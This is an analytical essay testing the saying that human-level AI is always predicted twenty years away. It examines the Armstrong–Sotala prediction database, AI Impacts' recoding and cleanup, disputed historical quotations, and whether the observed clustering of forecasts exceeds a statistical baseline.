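# Is human-level AI always predicted to be twenty years away? The evidence from recorded forecasts

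## The saying that AI is always twenty years away, and what would test it

Human-level AI means a machine comparable to a human in all cognitive abilities. Researchers and writers have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed without it that people joke it is always twenty years away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that when computers were new, people often expected such machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since been "receding at a rate of one year per year".

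Many of the forecasts survive in print, so the saying can be checked, and a few people have done most of that work. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's researchers had assembled the database when it was called the Singularity Institute. In May 2015 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published a corrected list of about 65 predictions as the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, read many of the famous old predictions in their original texts and found that some look different in context (Muehlhauser, 2016).

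### Simon and Good

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This is among the most quoted AI forecasts, and it had not come true by 1980. But Simon was writing about how companies would divide work between people and machines. He expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage: some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some of the less structured problem solving, and services where people need to meet face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI.

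That reads too much into comparative advantage, which concerns who is *relatively* better at a job. People can have it in work that machines do better. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), a study of the same essay, the economist Richard Langlois quotes Simon's own illustration. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm will then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the computer is faster than both. So the surviving jobs do not weaken Simon's technical forecast. He repeated elsewhere in the essay that machines would be able to take over every human function in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years". He also said he would be surprised if duplicating the brain's problem-solving took more than a decade. Simon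 gave better support for Muehlhauser's doubt when he remarked that machines were much further from replacing the eyes, the hands and the legs.

The other early statement comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a range of roughly 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The guess applies only if someone builds such a brain within a hundred years, which Good thought "odds on" but not certain. Because he allowed for the chance that nobody would, the date by which he gave it even odds must be somewhat later than 1979. His standard for "really useful" was also high, since he thought a mechanical brain would probably not meet it until it was close to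 the size at which it could design a better one.

Good's forecasts are a clear example of the saying. Muehlhauser found that Good gave 1978 as the date in a 1962 paper, then wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more probable than not before the end of the century. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, give or take ten years, which was some sixteen years later than the date he gave in 1962.

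Individual examples are easy to find, though. Armstrong and Sotala open their paper with Turing's 1950 forecast that machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000, which was fifty years away rather than twenty.

### Four claims in one saying

People who repeat the saying usually mean several things by it. *Human level AI is always 20 years in the future* (2014), a typical post from the blog SelfAwarePatterns, claims that predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years away, that they have done so for about sixty years, and that experts' predictions are no better than anyone else's. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

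Most of them depend on one quantity, the *time to AI*, which is the predicted year of human-level AI minus the year the prediction was made. For Simon's prediction, it is 1980 minus 1960, or 20 years.

The *clustering claim* is that more predictions have a time to AI of 15 to 25 years than any smooth spread of opinion would produce. It concerns all the predictions together, regardless of when people made them. The *constant-distance claim*, which some writers call Platt's law, is that the typical time to AI stays the same from decade to decade, so the predicted date keeps moving later. The two invented sets below, each with five predictions made a decade apart, show how the claims differ.

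| Year of prediction | Shrinking version: AI expected in | Time to AI | Constant version: AI expected in | Time to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1985 | 25 | 2000 | 40 |
| 1970 | 1992 | 22 | 2010 | 40 |
| 1980 | 2000 | 20 | 2020 | 40 |
| 1990 | 2008 | 18 | 2030 | 40 |
| 2000 | 2015 | 15 | 2040 | 40 |

In the shrinking version all five predictions fall in the band from 15 to 25 years, which is as much clustering as anyone could ask for, and yet the distance drops by ten years over four decades. In the constant version the distance never moves, and not one prediction is in the band. (With several predictions per decade, the distance could stay constant without any bunching at all: let one person say 5 years, another 40 and a third 100, and let their successors repeat it every ten years.)

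An observer could easily mistake the shrinking version for the constant one. The predicted date moves from 1985 to 2015, and someone who had watched four of those dates go by might well conclude that AI is always twenty years away. But the predicted date moves later by only three quarters of a year per year. If that trend continued, the current date would catch up with the predicted date around 2060, whereas in the constant version it never would.

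The table can't be used to test the other two claims because it doesn't show who made each prediction. The *Maes–Garreau law*, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007, is the claim that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive within their own lifetime or, in the strong form, just before their death. Testing it requires the predictors' ages, because a date 40 years away falls within the expected lifetime of a 30-year-old but well outside that of a 60-year-old.

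Another claim is that experts do no better than anyone else. This could mean that experts and non-experts give the same dates, which anyone can check with a list of predictions. It could also mean that experts' dates are no more accurate, which is much harder to establish before the event has happened.

### What the date is a date of

A predicted year for human-level AI means little unless we know how the forecaster defines the term. Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine capable of cognitive performance comparable to a human's. AI Impacts (2014) defines it similarly, as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, but lists questions this definition leaves open, including cost. A machine that matches a person's abilities for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one sense, but no employer would replace a worker with it. Two forecasters who agree about every coming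 development could therefore name different years if one means human-level AI at any price and the other means AI that costs no more than a human worker.

Mach​ine skills also develop unevenly. Grace (2015) pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that a machine with the full set of human abilities will be far beyond human level in many of them, as computers have long been in arithmetic. A forecaster who pictures a rough equal of a person is therefore predicting a different event from one who pictures a machine with no remaining weakness. Later surveys of researchers used a strict definition, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Simon's "any work that a man can do" is close to that, and Good's "really useful" brain may or may not be. The old statements are seldom precise enough to separate these meanings, so the analysts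 settled for the loose sense of a machine broadly comparable to a human.

### Why twenty years?

The usual explanation is that researchers have an incentive to say AI is about twenty years off. They get credit for working on something that will matter, and nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who forecast radical change. He argues that most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and that those that will reshape the world in under fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. A listener could therefore respond to a shorter forecast by asking where the prototype is, whereas twenty years leaves time for a series of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe.

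Forecasters could have two motives for choosing a date, attention and safety, which would lead to different predictions. If they want an audience, about twenty years should suit forecasters of any age. If they want to be retired before anyone can check, a 30-year-old needs a date about 35 years away, while a 60-year-old needs one only five or ten years away. If forecasters of all ages say "about twenty years", that fits the wish for attention much better than the wish for safety.

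Simon doesn't fit the safety motive well, because someone guarding his reputation would have picked later dates. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, a claim that any newspaper reader could check and a date he could expect to live to see. He was still answering for his forecasts in 1994. Langlois reports that he told an interviewer that year that all of them had come true except the one about chess.

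Simple error would explain the early dates just as well as incentives. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, some of the pioneers believed that understanding chess would mean understanding human thought, and that working out how people think was a minor problem that would take a matter of years. People who believed this could have predicted twenty years without any career motive. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that the evidence for the incentive explanation "seems weak". The explanation also assumes that forecasts follow the twenty-year pattern, which has to be established first.

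### What a fair test needs

Testing whether forecasts follow this pattern requires a rule for collecting statements, a rule for turning them into dates, and a baseline to compare the result with.

The first step is to decide which predictions to collect, because there are so many. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, counting surveys as well as individual statements. A collection of the memorable ones will include Simon's. Collecting only dated predictions will leave out the sceptics, since people who think AI is remote have little reason to name a year. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a bridge "a long way in the future" that people might never come to. Because Shannon gave no date, such a collection would exclude him while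 including the optimists of his generation.

The collector also has to decide whether to count Good once or four times, and whether to include secondhand quotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough mistakes in the article (it calls Turing "Ronald") to take the denial seriously. Including the quotation may make the early forecasts look more extreme than they were.

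The rule for assigning dates matters just as much. A coder can treat Simon's "within twenty years" as a deadline and enter 1980, or treat it as a range and enter the midpoint, 1970. The choice matters most when the range is wide. John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", which a coder could enter as 1982, the near end of the range, or 2229, the midpoint. McCarthy presumably meant that he did not know, so neither year represents his view fairly. Fixing the rule in advance at least stops the coder from choosing whichever year suits the argument.

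People who repeat the saying often leave out a baseline. Some predictions will land between 15 and 25 years away whatever the forecasters' motives. If predictions were spread evenly over the next fifty years, a fifth would fall in that band, and more would if they rose to a smooth peak near twenty years. To show clustering, the recorded share has to be higher than that. To test whether the predicted distance stays constant because of bias, the comparison is with a sensible forecaster who learns nothing new. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived already, will name the same distance in 1980 as in 1960. AI Impacts points out that reasonable expectations can behave this way, so a constant distance does not prove bias.

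The Maes–Garreau law needs the most careful test, because predictions clustered around twenty years can produce the same pattern. If people who expect to live to 80 all say "twenty years", everyone under 60 has predicted AI within their own lifetime, whether or not they fear death. The number of predictions that fall before the predictor's expected death is therefore weak evidence for the law. A better test is whether older predictors name nearer dates than younger ones.

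## How 257 statements about AI became a list of dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected the statements in the original database by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Luke Muehlhauser, who later criticized the database, and the Singularity Institute commissioned the work, and Kaj Sotala sorted the results into categories. The team defined "prediction" broadly. Armstrong wrote in an August 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, that even an argument such as "computers can't think because they don't have bodies" qualified. Armstrong and Sotala also counted plans for building an AI and scenarios about what would follow if one existed, such as mass unemployment caused by a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run.

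Most of the 257 statements give no date for AI. Armstrong found 95 that he could construe as giving one, and he stressed the word "construed" because very few people had named a year and attached a 50% chance to it. Some entries gave a range of years, some were surveys of many experts, and others concerned a child-like machine or a superintelligent one. Armstrong needed a single year for each entry to plot them on one graph, and he assigned all 95 himself.

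### One year per prediction

Armstrong called this year the predictor's median estimate of human-level AI, meaning roughly when that person expected it. He published his rules with the data and explains them in *AI timeline prediction data*. When someone gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded it down, so "between 2020 and 2045" becomes 2032. When someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. For a survey, he took the median expert's answer. When someone gave a date only for a machine below or above human level, he used that date unchanged.

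The survey rule discards the most information. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, and the original database records their answers as a single prediction. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of them expected adult human-level machines in 20 years or less and 42% in more than 50 years, so the median answer was between 20 and 50 years. Armstrong's graph gives the whole survey the same weight as one journalist's prediction and doesn't show that the respondents disagreed.

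Armstrong defended the rule about weaker and stronger machines by pointing out that the list had few predictions about either, in roughly equal numbers. A date for a machine below human level is too early for human-level AI, and a date for a superintelligent one is probably too late, so the errors might roughly cancel in an average. They don't cancel in a count of predictions that fall 15 to 25 years away, because each error can move a prediction into or out of that range.

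Phrases such as "within thirty years" or "during this century" were harder for Armstrong to code because, like Simon's "within twenty years", they can mean a range or a deadline. The rules don't specify which reading to use, so he read extracts from the papers and decided case by case. The two readings of "within thirty years" give dates fifteen years apart.

I. J. Good's 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century shows how much can depend on the coding rule. A coder who treats it as a range from 1965 to 2000 enters the midpoint, 1982, while one who treats it as a deadline enters 2000. With the midpoint, Good's predicted date moves steadily later across his papers of 1962, 1965 and 1970, from 1978 to 1982 to 1994. If the coder enters 2000 instead, the date jumps 22 years between the first two papers and then moves back six years in the third. The midpoint looks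 like the better guess at what Good believed in 1965, although one case can't show that it is the better rule.

The midpoint rule can also make a prediction appear to fit the saying when its deadline does not. Someone who says "within forty years" has named a deadline well outside the band from 15 to 25 years, but the midpoint is 20 years away. The same happens to any deadline between 30 and 50 years off. If Armstrong read many such phrases as ranges, some of the predictions in the band are there because he took the midpoint.

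He wrote that he had made "somewhat arbitrary choices" and that some biases had certainly crept in. He also released a second copy of the data without his estimates, and asked readers to decide on their criteria in advance and then use that copy to make their own. Because he was the only coder, nobody could tell how often another person would have picked a different year.

### Two dates instead of one

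AI Impacts took up the invitation. It recorded up to two years for each person, depending on what the statement implies, instead of guessing one. The *minimum probable year* (minPY) is the earliest year at which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The *maximum improbable year* (maxIY) is the latest year at which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. If someone expects AI "in about 2045", both are 2045. If someone merely disagrees that we will have it in 2050, the maxIY is 2050 and there is no minPY, because the speaker hasn't named a year by which AI will probably exist.

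The table applies both systems to four hypothetical statements dated 2010. The entries for Armstrong's system follow from his published rules.

| Statement made in 2010 | Armstrong's median estimate | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will come in about 100 years" | 2110 | 2110 | 2110 |
| "AI will come within 100 years" | 2060 as a range, 2110 as a deadline | 2110 | none |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080, the only year on offer | none | 2080 |
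| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | 2505 as a range, 3000 as a deadline | 3000 | none |

The systems give the same date for "about 100 years" but can differ by fifty years on "within 100 years". The midpoint rule can place these two phrases half a century apart, and AI Impacts doubts that the people who use them mean such different dates. But the minPY of 2110 errs in the other direction, because someone confident of AI within 100 years presumably thinks it more likely than not somewhat sooner. The minPY is safe only as an upper limit, meaning that the speaker's real even-odds date is 2110 or earlier.

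A statement like "obviously before 3000" gives a nearly useless limit. The speaker might expect AI in 2050 and have picked 3000 to make a point about people who think it impossible. AI Impacts would still record 3000, and warns that a reader can easily forget how far this is from the earliest date the speaker had in mind. Armstrong's midpoint of 2505 is nearer to 2050, but it isn't an estimate either, because no rule can recover a date that the speaker didn't give.

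Armstrong's system most misrepresents the sceptic who says "not by 2080". This person may expect AI in 2090, in 2500 or never, but the system has only one column for dates, so it records 2080, just as it would for someone who expects AI in that year. AI Impacts' version puts 2080 in the maxIY column, where it means "no earlier than this".

Two columns can also preserve a forecast's vagueness. A literal reading of McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" gives a maxIY of 1982 and a minPY of 2477 under AI Impacts' definitions. Those two dates show how little he claimed to know more fairly than any single year would.

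A minPY also depends on what the person was asked. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 will say yes when asked whether there will be AI in 2060, and the database will record 2060. AI Impacts therefore treats its graph of minPYs as an upper bound, because the dates by which people actually give AI even odds are earlier than the graph shows.

Armstrong's number is a guess at what each person believed, and it can be too early or too late. AI Impacts' numbers are limits, and their errors are mostly in a known direction, with minPYs too late and maxIYs too early. Neither is ideal for finding out whether predictions bunch in a ten-year band.

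### From 95 predictions to about 65

Before recoding the predictions, Katja Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano cleaned up the list for AI Impacts. They removed the summary results of large surveys, including Michie's, because they thought a survey median was too different from one person's public statement to belong in the same list. They deleted predictions duplicated across sources and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. They also dropped some data that looked biased in a way they couldn't correct, for instance because only early dates could have been included. They fixed typos and added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

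AI Impacts also removed a person's repeat predictions if they came less than ten years apart. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) lists five people who appear at least twice in the original database: Good, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their entries make up a little over a tenth of the database. Of Good's statements from 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970, the ten-year rule would keep those from 1959 and 1970, whether one starts with the earliest or the latest.

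That seems a sensible compromise. Kurzweil shouldn't count five times just because he gives a lot of interviews, but a forecaster who names a new date after a decade gives us evidence about whether forecasts recede. The ten-year cut-off is still arbitrary, and for Good it hides the period when his date changed most, if his 1965 statement is read as a deadline.

Surveys and statements are also harder to separate than the edit suggests. The edited database includes 23 forecasts from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted with scientists and other thinkers in 2011 and 2012. Kruel asked them all roughly the same questions, so Muehlhauser is tempted to treat the interviews as a survey. AI Impacts places them somewhere between the two and uses them in its analyses of both.

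After these changes, the list had about 65 predictions instead of 95. The count is approximate because AI Impacts kept changing the data as it found gaps and errors. It last updated its page in December 2020. The deleted entries are still on a separate sheet of the spreadsheet, most with a reason, so anyone who disagrees with a deletion can put the entry back.

AI Impacts used its own methods to address some of Armstrong and Sotala's questions, rather than repeating their tests on the shorter list. Many of the results of those tests depend on judgement, such as whether two graphs show a "visible difference". If AI Impacts had judged differently, nobody could have told whether the change in data or the change in judge was responsible. A finding from 2012 therefore doesn't automatically hold for the edited database, and a disagreement between the two groups may come from the entries, the coding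 or the test.

### What the changes did to the averages

AI Impacts calculated the mean and the median of the predicted years at each stage.

| | Original database, median estimate | Edited database, median estimate | Edited database, minPY | Edited database, maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |

"Median" has two meanings here. Each person's median estimate is the year Armstrong assigned to that person, and the bottom row gives the middle value when all those years are sorted.

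That middle value was 2030 both before and after the clean-up, which removed about a third of the entries. Changing the coding moved it by seven years for minPY and by three for maxIY. How the coder read the statements therefore affected the typical date more than which statements were on the list, though neither affected it much.

The means are much less stable because a few people gave very distant dates. For example, predictions of 2020, 2025, 2030, 2040 and 2060 have a median of 2030 and a mean of 2035. If the last person says 3012 instead of 2060, the mean jumps to 2225, which is far from all five predictions. The median is still 2030 because it depends only on how many predictions lie on each side of it, and 3012 is on the same side as 2060.

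The year 3012 is a real entry. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, left it off her chart of the data; someone had predicted it in 2012. If all 65 predictions in the edited database had a minPY and this was one of them, removing it would lower the mean minPY from 2067 to about 2052. So one person may account for fifteen years of the average. (Readers who look up the chart should know that its caption attaches the explanations of minPY and maxIY to the wrong names. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, reproduces the caption with the same slip.)

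How such an entry is coded can also shift the mean. A date exactly a thousand years ahead probably began as a round phrase. If the phrase was "in about a thousand years", both systems give 3012. If it was "within a thousand years" and Armstrong read it as a range, his system gives 2512. With 65 entries, that difference alone would make his mean nearly eight years earlier than the mean minPY.

Outliers also help explain why the mean rose from 2040 to 2046 when AI Impacts cleaned the list. Based on the totals, the thirty or so entries removed, net of additions, had an average date of about 2027, which is unremarkable. The clean-up mostly removed ordinary predictions, so the extreme ones had more effect on the mean.

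The original database includes a prediction by Armstrong himself, who said in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207. He entered it as a non-expert prediction and told readers he no longer stood by it. He and Sotala left it off their main graph, along with the six other predictions for years after 2100. AI Impacts calls the means it calculated "fairly meaningless", and the medians are the better summary.

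Even the medians can't show whether the saying is true, because they mix predictions from different decades. A forecast of 1980 made in 1960 and a forecast of 2030 made in 2010 are fifty years apart in the table, although both put AI twenty years away. A test of the saying has to use the number of years between when each forecast was made and the date it gives for AI.

### The *Life* article

Coding rules can't correct errors in the sources. Muehlhauser reports that the collectors assembled much of the data without access to primary sources, and when he looked up the originals, he often found that later accounts had misreported them. He also found several forecasts that qualified for the list but weren't on it.

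The worst case he describes is Minsky's supposed forecast of three to eight years, which appeared in a November 1970 *Life* article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The quotation clearly describes a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and "play office politics", and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. If Minsky said this, it is one of the boldest forecasts in the field's history.

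He probably didn't. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with Darrach, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything to Darrach. Darrach also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without a signal from Earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier notes that it could barely get down a straight corridor.

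Crevier reports that Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal. The forecast could still have come true when he first denied it, so his denial carries more weight than if he had waited for it to fail. In a book published in 1997 he was still calling the quotation "made up". It also fits poorly with what he had published under his own name. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which is optimistic but much longer than three to eight years.

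Some doubt remains, because Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky also later recalled that in 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981. Minsky may have been less cautious in 1970 than he remembered. That would not make the quotation genuine, though, and the case against Darrach's reporting doesn't depend on Minsky's memory.

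The article is nevertheless in the original database. Armstrong and Sotala cite it in their introduction as an example of the view that AI is just around the corner, and Grace's post shows that the entry is under Darrach's name, not Minsky's. For each prediction Sotala had recorded how the predictor arrived at it, choosing from eight labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "philosophical argument". Darrach's label is "expert authority", which covers non-experts who rely on what experts tell them as well as experts who give no reasons. (The 2012 paper treated this label as a mark of expertise, a misunderstanding that Sotala (2016) acknowledged in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, so the journalist counted as an expert.)

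Neither the paper nor Grace's post gives the year that Armstrong assigned to the article, and his rules allow at least two possible years. If the entry represents only the Minsky quotation, the range is 1973 to 1978 and the midpoint, rounded down, is 1975. But Darrach also wrote that many of the other researchers he consulted found the forecast somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. A coder who treats the article as a collection of expert opinions would look for the median expert and might well enter 1985. AI Impacts' system, applied to the quotation alone, gives a maxIY of 1973 and a minPY of 1978.

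A more careful database would omit the article and use Minsky's own sentence from 1967, but that sentence doesn't give an exact date. If a generation is thirty years, "within a generation" could be recorded as 1997, the deadline, or 1982, the midpoint.

One doubtful entry among 95 predictions, or even 65, barely changes the median. It matters much more for the early years, because the edited database has only six predictions from before 1980. A single invented quotation among those six would be a sixth of the evidence about what people expected in the field's first decades.

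## Do predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead?

Armstrong and Sotala counted the predictions that fall about 15 to 25 years ahead but did not calculate a baseline for comparison.

### The 2012 count

In Armstrong and Sotala's paper, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for AI to arrive 16 to 25 years later. This total combines the counts from their separate graphs for experts and non-experts. The band is usually called "15 to 25", but their count excludes predictions of exactly 15 years and includes those of exactly 25.

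In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong reports that the number of predictions falls gradually beyond 25 years, apart from a slight rise at 50, and that twelve predictions are more than 75 years ahead. Excluding those twelve, he finds 40% of predictions between 15 and 25 years ahead and 50% between 15 and 30. The 36% figure, which includes them, is fairer because excluding them raises the percentage without adding any predictions to the 15-to-25-year range.

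His percentages also show that the peak ends sharply. Half of the remaining 83 predictions, 41 or 42, fall either in the band or at 26 to 30 years. The band holds 34 of these, an average of 17 per five-year stretch, which leaves only seven or eight at 26 to 30 years. The count therefore drops by more than half just past 25 years, which is too steep for a gentle curve.

Armstrong and Sotala first called the experts' share, 34%, "weak evidence" that experts prefer to place AI 15 to 25 years away. In the paper's conclusion, they drop the word "weak" and write of evidence that experts were "systematically preferring" that range. Their abstract makes a different claim, that predictions of 15 to 25 years are the most common. That could be true even if nobody favoured twenty years, because some range has to be the most common in any set of varied predictions.

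### How many to expect anyway

The expected number depends on how opinions are ordinarily distributed. The two curves below are only illustrations, and none of the analysts used them. Both have a median of 30 years, the median time to AI that AI Impacts reports for its edited database.

The simpler one is an exponential curve, in which predictions thin out at a steady rate from the first year. Half the forecasters expect AI within 30 years, half of the rest expect it in the 30 years after that, and so on. The share who expect it more than *t* years ahead is 2 to the power of −*t*/30, which is 71% for 15 years and 56% for 25 years. The remaining 15% expect it between 15 and 25 years ahead, which is about 14 out of 95 predictions.

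An exponential curve describes these forecasts poorly because it makes next year the most popular answer. A lognormal curve is more realistic. It starts near zero, rises to a peak and then falls away in a long tail. It spreads forecasts around the median by ratio, so as many people name less than half the median as name more than double it. Its width depends on the log standard deviation. If that is 0.8, about two-thirds of forecasts fall within a factor of 2.2 of the median, which here means between 13 and 67 years.

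Dividing each edge of the band by the median, taking the logarithm, and dividing that by 0.8 puts 15 years at 0.87 standard deviations below the median and 25 years at 0.23 below. In a normal distribution, 19% of cases lie below the lower edge and 41% below the upper one, so 22% lie between them, or 21 predictions out of 95.

| | 15 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve, median 30 | 14 (15%) | 17 (18%) |
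| Lognormal curve, median 30 | 21 (22%) | 12 (13%) |
| Recorded predictions, 2012 | 34 (36%) | 12 (13%) |

Outside the 15-to-25-year band, the lognormal curve fits the recorded predictions well. It gives twelve predictions beyond 75 years, the same number Armstrong counted, and about nine between 25 and 30 years, where he counted seven or eight. Inside the band, there are 13 more recorded predictions than the curve gives.

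The curve peaks at about 16 years, although its median is 30, because it has a long right tail. "About twenty years" would therefore be among the most common answers even if forecasters had no special preference for it, so the claim in the abstract doesn't establish clustering.

This calculation uses a median of 30 years from AI Impacts' minPY dates, which tend to be late, so Armstrong's own estimates may have a lower median. But lowering the median makes little difference if the curve still puts twelve predictions beyond 75 years. The band then contains 19 predictions with a median of 25 years, and 17 with a median of 20.

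A narrower lognormal curve centred on the band could reach 34, but it would leave less than one prediction beyond 75 years. No single curve of this kind fits both the peak and the tail. Two groups of forecasters could produce both, if one expected AI fairly soon and the other thought it remote. The peak would then be the first group's opinion, and no one would have to favour the number twenty.

### Chance, and where to draw the band

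A surplus of 13 could be due to chance. In the comments under *AI timeline predictions*, readers raised that possibility about other features of the graphs. One wrote that the differences between the experts' histogram and the amateurs' were "clearly within the range of random fluctuations", and argued that people notice such differences because they don't see the many other random samples that would look just as different. This reader was more than 95% confident that a formal analysis would find nothing. Armstrong agreed, and said he hadn't run one because, with so little data and so many possible biases, it would give only "a spurious feeling of certainty". Another reader thought the rise at 50 years was small enough to be chance.

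The peak is harder to dismiss than either of those. If 95 people drew their answers independently from the lognormal curve, the band would usually contain between about 17 and 25 of them. It would contain 34 or more only about once in a thousand tries. Armstrong's worry about spurious certainty applies to this figure, because the calculation assumes that the predictions are independent and that someone chose the band before seeing the data.

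The predictions are not independent. Five people account for a little over a tenth of the original database, and many of the others knew one another or read the same books. Muehlhauser found that three groups made about 70% of the individual forecasts that AI Impacts had plotted: the earliest AI scientists, a "tight-knit group of futurists" that emerged in the 1990s, and Alexander Kruel's interviewees. If forecasters repeated one another's views in groups of three, 95 predictions would carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. The standard deviation would then grow from four to seven, and chance alone would produce a surplus of 13 or more a few times in a hundred.

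The band was not fixed in advance either. Armstrong began with a different stereotype, that people put any new technology 20 to 30 years away. He found that this was not quite borne out by the histogram, "but a 15-25 one would be". In an uneven histogram, some ten-year band will always look full. If the 34 predictions divide evenly between the two halves of the band, about 25 of the 95 lie between 21 and 30 years, where the lognormal curve would put 18. Armstrong's original stereotype would have given a much less striking result. His advice to settle coding criteria in advance also applies to the choice of band.

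But this objection has limits. The popular saying is that human-level AI is always twenty years away, and 15 to 25 years is the obvious band around that figure. Someone testing the saying, rather than the stereotype about new technologies, would probably have chosen that band without looking at the histogram.

### Round numbers and halved deadlines

Ordinary rounding to twenty doesn't explain the surplus of predictions between 15 and 25 years. Someone who expects AI in 18 or 23 years and says "twenty" was already in that range, so rounding moves answers toward the middle of the range but brings in few from outside it.

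Coarser rounding would produce a cluster this large. If forecasts followed the lognormal curve but every forecaster rounded to the nearest of 10, 20, 50 or 100 years, everyone between 15 and 35 years would say 20. The share of forecasts in the 15-to-25-year band would then rise from 22% to 38%, slightly more than the recorded 36%. But about 30% of forecasters would say 50, and the histogram has only a slight rise there. Some forecasters may round this coarsely, but most can't be doing so.

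People are also drawn to round calendar years. A reader who redrew Armstrong's scatter plot noticed four predictions for 2200 and thought the year was chosen as a round number in the distant future. The year 2030 is also round, and anyone who named it between 2005 and 2014 was predicting 15 to 25 years ahead.

Armstrong's midpoint rule could also explain the surplus, but only if he happened to halve the long deadlines and not the short ones. Halving can bring a distant deadline into the band, and it can also take predictions out, because "within twenty years" becomes ten. Halving every distance in the lognormal spread would have raised the band's share only from 22% to 24%.

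### A favourite distance or a favourite date

The peak could also be genuine but not caused by a habit of saying "twenty years". In an online discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper in November 2012, a reader suggested that experts might be forming a consensus about the calendar date. A large part of the database was recent, because the subject had attracted a great deal of attention in the preceding years. If many people write about AI within a few years of one another and most of them expect it around 2030, their predictions will cluster at about twenty years ahead.

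Armstrong doubted it, because his impression was that forecasters very rarely quoted one another, and he had seen no sign of a consensus. Many of the predictions looked to him like individual guesses. The reader replied that forecasters could be influenced by predictions they didn't cite, because people absorb dates from background reading. While collecting forecasts of the 2012 US election, the reader had seen forecasters follow one another's blogs, though the pages containing their predictions didn't show this.

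Muehlhauser's finding about the three groups supports the reader's view on this point, because futurists in a tight-knit group can know what the others think without citing them. It is weaker evidence for a consensus on a particular year, since people who talk to each other can still disagree.

The reader who redrew the scatter plot also tried to sort the predictions by the calendar years they named, and saw four or five clusters. The largest strongly favoured the 2020s and 2030s. Someone else objected that clusters found by eye in so few predictions would probably not appear again in new data, and the first reader conceded that they had been looking for a reasonable and interesting story. The same caution applies to the histogram, where people also see a shape first and explain it afterwards.

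A histogram of distances can't separate the two explanations, because it leaves out when people made their predictions. The only test the reader in the November discussion could think of was to wait and see whether experts still named dates around 2040 in the 2020s and 2030s. If they did, the distance would shrink each year, whereas people with a habit of saying "twenty years" would start naming 2050 instead.

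### Armstrong's recount in 2016

Armstrong counted the predictions again in 2016, using AI Impacts' edited database. He did this for Grace's correction to his paper with Sotala, contributing new graphs to replace those for experts and non-experts. Across the whole database, 36% of the predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, and 22% fell more than 75 years ahead.

The 36% matches the 2012 figure but covers a band 50% wider. On average, each year of the band holds 2.4% of the predictions in the recount, compared with about 3.6% in the original count, so the peak is a good deal flatter.

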